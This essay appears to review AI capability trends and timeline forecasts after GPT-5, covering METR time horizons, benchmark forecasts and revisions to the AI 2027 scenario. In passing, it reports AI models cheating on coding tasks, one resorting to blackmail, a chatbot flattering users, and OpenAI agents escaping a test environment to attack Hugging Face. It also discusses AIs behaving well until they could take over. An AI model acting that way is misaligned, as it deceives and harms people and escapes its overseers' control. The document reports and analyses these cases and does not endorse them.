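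After GPT-5, some advocates worried that governments would swing between concern and complacency with each good or bad release. Their proposed remedies included interactive demonstrations of what models could do, laws requiring companies to tell governments what capabilities they expected next, and more vivid stories like *AI 2027*. The demonstrations and laws would give officials something steadier to go on than the public mood. Vivid stories carry a risk because they need dates. Ord observes that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

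In June 2025, before the launch, Valentine proposed a way to hold the movement to account. If the situation in 2028 still felt much as it did in 2025, the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom. Valentine expected that it would instead say timelines were a little longer than it had thought and AGI was still around the corner. The leading reply to the post objected that most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would not surprise them. This is a reasonable summary of the forecasts, but far more outsiders had heard of 2027 than of 2032 to 2037. Valentine's test also has no clear criterion, since people will disagree about whether 2028 feels like 2025.

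Marcus, among others, complained that the alarm itself had done harm. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argued that talk of near-AGI had made governments covet unreliable technology and use it in war, while drawing attention away from cybercrime and deepfakes. Marcus also feared that false alarms would lead people to ignore warnings when real AGI arrived. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) responded with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus also wants governments to regulate the industry, so this disagreement is mostly about the dates.

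### Whether a warning without a date can be wrong

Advocates who drop the date face a different objection, that no evidence could prove them wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and Erdil is the forecaster whose median date is 2045. They argue that the book's theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, and none that anyone can check on today's AI. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, they write, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They grant that the models could be hiding their motives, but reply that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be planning to poison everyone, and nobody takes that seriously without specific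 evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing models, including a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, another that resorted to blackmail, and a version of ChatGPT that began to flatter its users excessively after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also cheat, blackmail and flatter, so these cases don't show that AI has alien motives. This reply addresses the claim about alien motives better than the worry about control, because a company that trains a model to write honest code and gets one that cheats has failed to instil the behaviour it wanted, even if people cheat in the same way.

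One response on LessWrong, S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, argues that AIs might not try to take over unless they knew they could succeed. This is plausible, but it strengthens the objection. If an AI would behave well until it was powerful enough to win, its good behaviour beforehand is no evidence either way, and the theory loses one of the few tests people could run in time.

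Other defenders say that a prediction is testable only against a rival prediction. Suppose two people are watching a fire spread through a room with a dog in it. One says the fire will kill the dog, and the other says it will grow just as hot and leave the dog unharmed. They will agree about every observation until the last one, so the optimist's view is no more testable than the pessimist's. That is fair, and it means that people who are sure AI will go well also need to argue for their view. But anyone who claims to be 99% sure of doom should still understand AI well enough to make some unusual predictions about current models.

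The advocates' best answer is to divide the warning into parts and test the ones that can be tested. Researchers can measure whether AI is becoming more capable and whether developers can make models do what they intend, and neither measurement requires a date for AGI. The critics predict that control will keep improving. Barnett and colleagues say that models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Advocates should lower their estimates of the risk if deception and cheating become rarer as models grow more capable, even in tests designed to provoke them, while critics should raise theirs if models continue to find new ways around their instructions. Nobody can safely test the last step, whether losing control of a far more capable system would be fatal, so people have to rely on argument for that.

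Dates can return as probabilities, which time does test, though slowly. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in November 2026 that there was "maybe 20%" chance that within a year problems with misaligned AI would have killed or enslaved people or otherwise ended normal life. If life is normal in November 2027, someone who had ruled this out will have gained on Shlegeris by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

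in the odds. Had Shlegeris said 80%, the factor would have been five. A forecaster who hedges honestly therefore loses little by one quiet year, but also gives critics little chance to prove the forecast wrong.

Hedged warnings often go unheard. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger wennerberg (2026) complained that Shlegeris had buried the threat of extinction under paragraphs of dry qualifiers. Wennerberg thought protesters with posters reading "AI will kill us all" at least made the point clearly.

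## What happened to AI capabilities after GPT-5

If AI progress had stalled in August 2025, the next models should have been only slightly better than GPT-5. The first serious test came that November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models.

### Coding agents and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the same month. Programmers used both through coding agents, which let a model read, write and run code on a computer until it has finished a job. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026), an independent programmer, writes that he had not relied on Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, until then because he had to correct it too often for it to clearly save time. Opus 4.5 was the first model he had used in Claude Code that generally got things right by default. OpenAI's agent also became reliably useful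 to him that month. He and many others spent the December holidays experimenting with the agents, and by January they were ready to use them for their real work.

METR's 2025 trial had shown that programmers' impressions of their own speed are unreliable, but Willison could also point to finished work. In three weeks of November 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, he published eight new versions of two open-source projects and fixed problems he had put off for years.

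METR's measurements also rose quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model then was Opus 4.5, at about five hours. In February Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12. Less than two months after making her forecast, Cotra withdrew it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. She called the 12-hour estimate noisy and was more impressed by the results on individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

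In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. Earlier models could often find flaws in programs, but Mythos could also work out how to build attacks that used those flaws to break in. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Willison calls a "defanged Mythos" because it refuses security work. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating. A few weeks earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. A year after GPT-5, OpenAI was struggling to contain its models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI had plateaued.

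### Mathematics

The gains in mathematics were larger still. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check, rose from about 2% in late 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it had reached 94% by September 2026.

Models then began to solve problems that no mathematician had solved. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

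Almost nobody had expected this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, did predict it in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

These proofs are a problem for Marcus's argument that neural networks fail on anything unlike their training data, because the answers weren't in any training data. They are less of a problem for Newport's claim that the companies advance fastest where they can check results. A proof is either valid or not, so a company can set thousands of agents to work and keep the one attempt that succeeds, which few other jobs allow.

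### Where METR's measure runs out

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimating a time horizon requires many tasks that the model sometimes fails, and METR had few tasks longer than 16 hours. In March, METR (2026) had found that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but hardly changed those of older models.

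The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6, whose horizon had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes on METR's enlarged set of tasks. Opus 4.6 came out six months later, so a horizon of 12 hours means 1.75 doublings, or one every three and a half months. The doubling time would be more than ten months at the bottom of the range, which is slower than the long-run trend, and about six weeks at the top.

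METR then built longer and more open-ended tasks. The results were published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

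A rough calculation gives nearly the same rate. GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5. If its horizon was 40 hours, then the doubling time was

13 ÷ log₂(2,400 ÷ 214) ≈ 3.7 months

If the time horizon on METR's tasks had kept doubling every seven months, its average pace since 2019, it would have reached only about 13 hours. So progress on these tasks after GPT-5 was roughly twice as fast as the long-run trend.

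Criticisms of METR's method have mostly not overturned that conclusion. The LessWrong member ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in several ways, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that has not been tested.

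Nguyen and Fithian's objection does not apply to this growth, which all occurred above the range they had found unusually easy, between two and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

It is less clear whether progress sped up in general. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. It found none on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of older data for that test, too little to rule one out.

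### How forecasters did

A forecast made before the launch is a fairer standard than people's memories of what they expected. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, where AI would stand at the end of that year. The website AI Digest had recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. They were mostly early in their careers and expected unusually fast progress. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

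| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
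| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

If models had stopped improving in August, forecasts this optimistic should have been well above the December results. They were too high on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and that may be because scores had little room to rise, since all the models Epoch AI had tested could together solve only 87% of its problems.

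Survey respondents underestimated AI revenue by almost half, which Epoch AI found the most striking result. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from the correct starting figure would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did.

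Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected them later. Accurate forecasts for 2025 were therefore no evidence for either group's view of AGI.

In October 2026 Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of events with earlier predictions. He checked his own forecasts and those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. Many of the predictions came from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, the month GPT-5 launched.

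Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. Experts came closer but also expected too little. Most panel members expected the length of task that models complete 80% of the time to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, while Epoch AI's forecasters had expected 40% by the end of 2025. He had also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, by the end of 2026, but the best model reached 53% a year before then.

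Todd thinks he made two mistakes. He thought the faster progress since 2024 might fade, so he often predicted a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He also judged gains in scores by percentage points, even though on a steady exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Only company leaders' forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and Todd says they were not far off. He suggests reading "six months" in their predictions as six to 18 months. By that rule, Altman's prediction that agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 has held up for programming, but so far for little else.

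Todd scored the forecasts early, which favours his conclusion. A forecast of 23% by December 2026 was proved too low as soon as a model reached 53%. A forecast that is too high cannot be proved wrong until its deadline, so some of the optimists' mistakes may not be visible yet. Todd's own forecast that the leading companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year may turn out to be one of them. But early scoring cannot explain the FrontierMath result, because in September 2026 models nearly reached the score he had predicted for 2030.

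### The gap inside the companies

A month after Todd's article, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these measurements were misleading because benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He compared the measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how well AI agents did research tasks given to them by the companies' staff.

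The comparison includes estimated time horizons because METR had not measured every new model. Forecasters, including Todd, derived these estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind such an index. A single test can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score zero, so the paper uses a statistical model to combine many tests into one long scale. Forecasters can then estimate a model's time horizon from what is typical of models at its place on that scale.

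At 80% success, Naam found that horizons estimated this way were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing gives the lengths themselves:

26.7 hours ÷ 133 ≈ 12 minutes at OpenAI

26.7 hours ÷ 177 ≈ 9 minutes at Google

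This is the strongest evidence against the optimists, because it comes from companies that have an incentive to advertise what their models can do. If agents are reliable at these companies' own work only on tasks that would take a person about ten minutes, a claim that they can do a week's work needs heavy qualification.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 26.7-hour figure is a high estimate. Todd thought METR's 80% horizon was on course to reach about six hours by the end of the year. Six hours is 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is close to Naam's smaller ratios. METR also measures how long tasks take people new to a project, who in its own experiment took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI judged its tasks by how long its own researchers would need, that difference alone could reduce a 30-fold gap to between twofold and sixfold. OpenAI's staff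 may also have asked for things that no agent could have done, an objection Naam answers in an addendum.

The remaining problem is mostly reliability. Using OpenAI's November figures, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably between two and three hours, more than ten times their 80% horizon of 12 minutes. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was only about five and a half times the 80% horizon. In real work, agents succeed on many long tasks but still fail on a fair number of short ones, so someone has to check all their work.

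Naam's claim about speed matters more for the plateau. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. A benchmark that exaggerated by a constant factor would still show the right rate of progress, but a widening gap would mean that benchmark scores were rising faster than performance on real work. Four months is a short period, though, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that agents were succeeding more often. If people hand over harder tasks as the models improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the models' ability.

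### More code and the same judgment

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day running agents, and the top tenth spent more than $7,000. Researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments each than at any time since the company began tracking these measures in January 2025.

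Kahn described the 3.1 days as "research output", but OpenAI had called it effort, and an agent can work for a day on something nobody uses. OpenAI also warned that research had many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these numbers. More than half of the tasks that agents completed in four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model for its users.

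Outside the companies, too, agents have produced more code than projects can accept. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. METR's small study in August 2025 had found that none of 15 submissions was usable unchanged, so accepting half would be an improvement, though the projects and models differed. Maintainers would still have to review the changes to find out which half to accept.

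The gap was larger on work that depends on judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave tasks from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including the two ranked highest on Epoch AI's index. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. METR's November update, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), included similar tasks. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had been sceptical of GPT-5, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

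In September 2026 Willison was still reassuring audiences that people had a role because AI could not design a fun game. He then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make a dull strategy game of his "a LOT more fun". It spent 12 hours playing and adjusting the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. This is one person's judgment, but the only way to test whether a game is fun is to see whether people enjoy it.

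### The four plateau claims in December 2026

In August 2025, people used "plateau" for four claims: larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, ordinary users no longer noticed chatbots improving, AI was not changing work, and AGI was far off.

Outsiders still cannot settle whether larger training runs bring smaller gains, because the companies do not publish how much each source of progress contributed. Todd predicted in March 2025 that pre-training and three other sources would keep working through 2028, and he thinks all four have. Newport thinks pre-training hit a wall in 2024. The claim that gains were shrinking mattered in 2025 mainly because skeptics concluded that models would improve only slowly without larger runs, and that conclusion was wrong.

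Ordinary users have perhaps the best reason to say that little has changed, because models improved most at programming and mathematics, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would hardly notice. People who give a model tools and a difficult goal see much more improvement. Willison connected Fable 5.2 to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and it located the source of a beep to within about 40 centimetres.

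The claim about work has held up well for the economy as a whole. Todd had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he found none. The exceptions are in specific areas, such as software teams and the hiring of young people in exposed occupations. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters expected, but that may still be too little to show in national statistics.

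The claim that AGI is far off depends largely on whether AI can speed up AI research, and the evidence on that is suggestive but incomplete. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot on a single task with a measurable result, and it had no group working without AI.

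Another METR study estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that Anthropic maintains, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot easily judge for themselves. Anthropic said the removed material could help its competitors. Naam called the removal irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

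By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that could choose its own questions. In 2026, its agents did well-defined tasks under direction, and very little of the work researchers gave them was high-level planning. Whether AGI is near therefore depends heavily on whether models learn to judge which research is worth doing, which was their weakest ability in METR's tests.

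## How short-timeline forecasters revised their dates, and how they were received

*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research, a development that METR and OpenAI were struggling to measure in 2026. By January 2026 both forecasters had moved their dates for AGI later, and critics treated the change as an admission of failure. In April 2026 they moved the dates about halfway back.

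### The medians and the reasons for them

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median AGI forecasts the two men have given since 2018. It defines AGI demandingly, as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early versions of the group's model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
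| February 2025 | 2028 | | The gap between benchmarks and real work |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the finished model gave early dates for coding |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and AI tools slowing programmers down |
| August 2025, after GPT-5 | end of 2029 | | Discussion with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
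| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished new model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

The last row is a calculation. The group reported only that both AGI medians had moved about a year and a half sooner.

Two of the moves to later dates came before GPT-5. In February 2025 an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded Kokotajlo to give up 2027, his median since late 2022. They estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench's research problems, then added time for the parts of a real research job that the benchmark leaves out. Kokotajlo suspected that he found this convincing because of "events like the pretraining slowdown", the trend that Newport and Marcus emphasised. Lifland's two-year move in July followed corrections to the group's own model and what he called "downlift", evidently the result of METR's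 2025 trial.

The forecasters moved their dates later in 2025, but by much less than they had previously moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's forecast in 2018 implied a median of about 2070, and by December 2022 his median was 2027. Lifland's forecast went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, partly because he had badly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The later dates attracted attention because far more people were watching by then, and because the scenario's title included a year.

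### Faster progress and a later date

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was the forecaster who influenced Kokotajlo in August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt made his forecast later even though he calculated that METR's time horizon was growing faster, doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run.

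Greenblatt lengthened his timelines because he had thought even faster progress was fairly likely. At the start of 2025, companies were greatly expanding post-training, and he thought the best models might have a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

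His reasoning can be followed with GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability, which was 25 minutes. Greenblatt thought AI research might speed up substantially once models could do month-long tasks that reliably. A working month is about 10,000 minutes, so the horizon had to double

log₂(10,000 ÷ 25) ≈ 8.6 times

Greenblatt expected the length of benchmark tasks that AI could complete to double every 170 days, reaching a month in four years. Reaching a month by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. He also expected a gap of perhaps two years between month-long benchmark tasks and full automation of the engineering side of research, while Kokotajlo thought the gap was smaller. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that doublings would soon become much quicker, whereas Greenblatt gave 10 to 15%.

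Greenblatt did not think AI had plateaued. He took the year's results as a sign that progress would stay fairly fast for longer, rather than levelling off soon after GPT-4, as it might have. When a reader on Redwood Research's blog (2025) asked whether he was reading too much into one release, he replied that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that he had used the launch as an occasion to write up the whole year. A critic could truthfully report that Greenblatt's timeline had lengthened after GPT-5, but it would be misleading to cite this as support for the plateau claim.

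His forecast of steady 170-day doublings turned out to be too slow. In November 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is closer to the pace he had considered unlikely. This estimate is not conclusive, because METR measured it at 50% reliability and on a new set of tasks, but it suggests that he moved too far from his earlier forecast.

### A physicist reads the code

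Seven weeks before GPT-5's release, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the calculations behind *AI 2027*. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) examined the published code rather than the story. The code forecast the arrival of the "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

The most damaging point concerned the curve to which Lifland and Jurkovic had each given about a 40% chance. It started from a time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The times therefore form a series with a finite sum:

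4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times within 45 months, so its starting point hardly matters. Even a horizon of one nanosecond would become infinite in that time. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. titotal acknowledged that a curve may be a fair approximation for a few years even if it later becomes absurd. But the choice of curve largely determined this forecast, and the forecasters had given little reason to prefer it to others that also rise faster than an exponential.

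The alternative "exponential" curve wasn't exponential either, because the code also modeled AI speeding up AI research. When run backwards, that part of the code implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

The group preferred a method called "benchmarks and gaps", which supposedly began by fitting a curve to past RE-Bench scores. The simulation never used that fit, and relied instead on each forecaster's own estimate of when AI would master the benchmark. Lifland said that the fit had informed these estimates. A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared online did not come from the model either, and Lifland agreed that it did not represent the model. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves that could all be defended as fitting METR's measurements.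 Their predictions for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they would fix several mistakes, apologised for the graph and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They did not accept that the errors overturned their main claim, that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". An updated version of their model, with medians of 2029 and 2030, still put the chance of that at roughly 25 to 40%. They first expected the critique to barely change their overall median, but Lifland later added that it might change it significantly. They also defended using judgment about how AI behaves at horizons of months or years, since no data on this exist.

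That defence is reasonable, but if it is right, the code was less of an independent check than it appeared. One reader on LessWrong objected that informed guesses by people with a good record are a different kind of evidence from simple trend extrapolation. Lifland agreed that the number of adjustable settings was a reason for distrust. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi was grateful for the substance of titotal's work but thought it demanded too close a match with past data in places. He also disliked the word "bad" in its title.

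On AXRP, Lifland also credited a less visible critic, Peter Johnson, with leading him to problems in the model before titotal did. Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical objections but almost none of the arguments that such forecasts were not worth making. titotal's strongest complaint was that readers had based life decisions on the model. A disclaimer on the model would only partly have prevented this, because most of those readers had come for the story.

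### Why the new model gave later dates

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with a new one. Its first stage forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. This stage extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon, then accounts for AI helping with research and for companies eventually running short of chips, money and staff. Later stages estimate how soon AI would also become good at choosing experiments, and whether it would then improve itself faster and faster.

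AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the two versions using Lifland's settings. With every setting at its middle value, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that researchers need for experiments as well as training added about another. The remaining year came from changed estimates, mostly about the time horizon.

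Only about 0.6 years of the five-year revision came from METR's 80% horizon growing more slowly than the group had expected. The group wrote that improving the model had changed its views more than the new evidence had. Critics who attributed the revision to GPT-5 were therefore mostly wrong, though those who had called the original model poor could fairly feel vindicated.

Lifland set his median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, because his instinct to allow for unknown mistakes had served him well with the old model. He put a 10% chance on it arriving before mid-2027 and another 10% on it arriving after 2085. Kokotajlo still felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he decided that this intuition was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model. He put about a 9% chance on "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and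 6% on there still being no AGI in 2050.

The new model had weaknesses too. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable settings in it and finds it far too sensitive to one of them, which determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that setting alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight settings and predicts nearly complete automation of AI research in about 2032. That roughly agrees with Lifland's dates, but the new model's dates still deserve little confidence because they depend so heavily on one guess.

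### "Officially been postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now a bit longer still. He added that he now usually said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

Krishnan, who was still at the White House and had already said that imminent AGI had been disproved, objected to the scenario's title. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, described Krishnan as furious at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus, who was enjoying the moment, had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out and said there was only a very small chance that events would follow it. He now complained that the popular podcasts the White House took its cues from had promoted the scenario and refused to let him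 rebut it. In his view, the government had built its whole AI policy on a fantasy, and investors had built much of the economy on it.

Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, so this description was fair, but only just. Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". None of the revised forecasts supported that certainty. Greenblatt, whose dates were later than Kokotajlo's, still gave about a 15% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, when that term ends.

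The story reached a much larger audience on 6 January 2026, when the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. According to the Irish Examiner's republished version, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that many others had pushed their timelines back as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

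The Independent, the Daily Mirror and Inc published their own versions, and other outlets followed within a day. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) described the original scenario as a prediction that uncontrolled AI would destroy humanity and left out its second ending. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) presented the delay as good news from a "leading AI doomsayer".

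### A mode compared with a median

The AI Futures Project answered that the articles contained substantial errors. Several implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post had also compared the year the authors once considered most likely with a date the new model gave when every setting was at its median. That date came from Lifland's settings rather than Kokotajlo's, because the group's website used Lifland's unless visitors changed them. The website had labelled the settings, but the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

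Invented odds show how much difference the first mix-up can make. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The likeliest single year is 2027, so that is the mode. The running total is

5% + 20% + 15% = 40% by the end of 2028

40% + 12% = 52% by the end of 2029

so the median is in 2029. If a newspaper reports the mode in April and the median in January, its readers will learn of a two-year delay although the forecaster has not changed a single number.

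Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, delays of two and a half to three and a half years. Newspapers correctly reported that the dates had moved later, but they exaggerated the change and left readers thinking that the two forecasters had once been sure of 2027.

The Guardian's article noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, and it quoted Kokotajlo saying so. But its summary contrasted the early 2030s with 2027, and other outlets repeated that misleading contrast. The group admitted some responsibility, since it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

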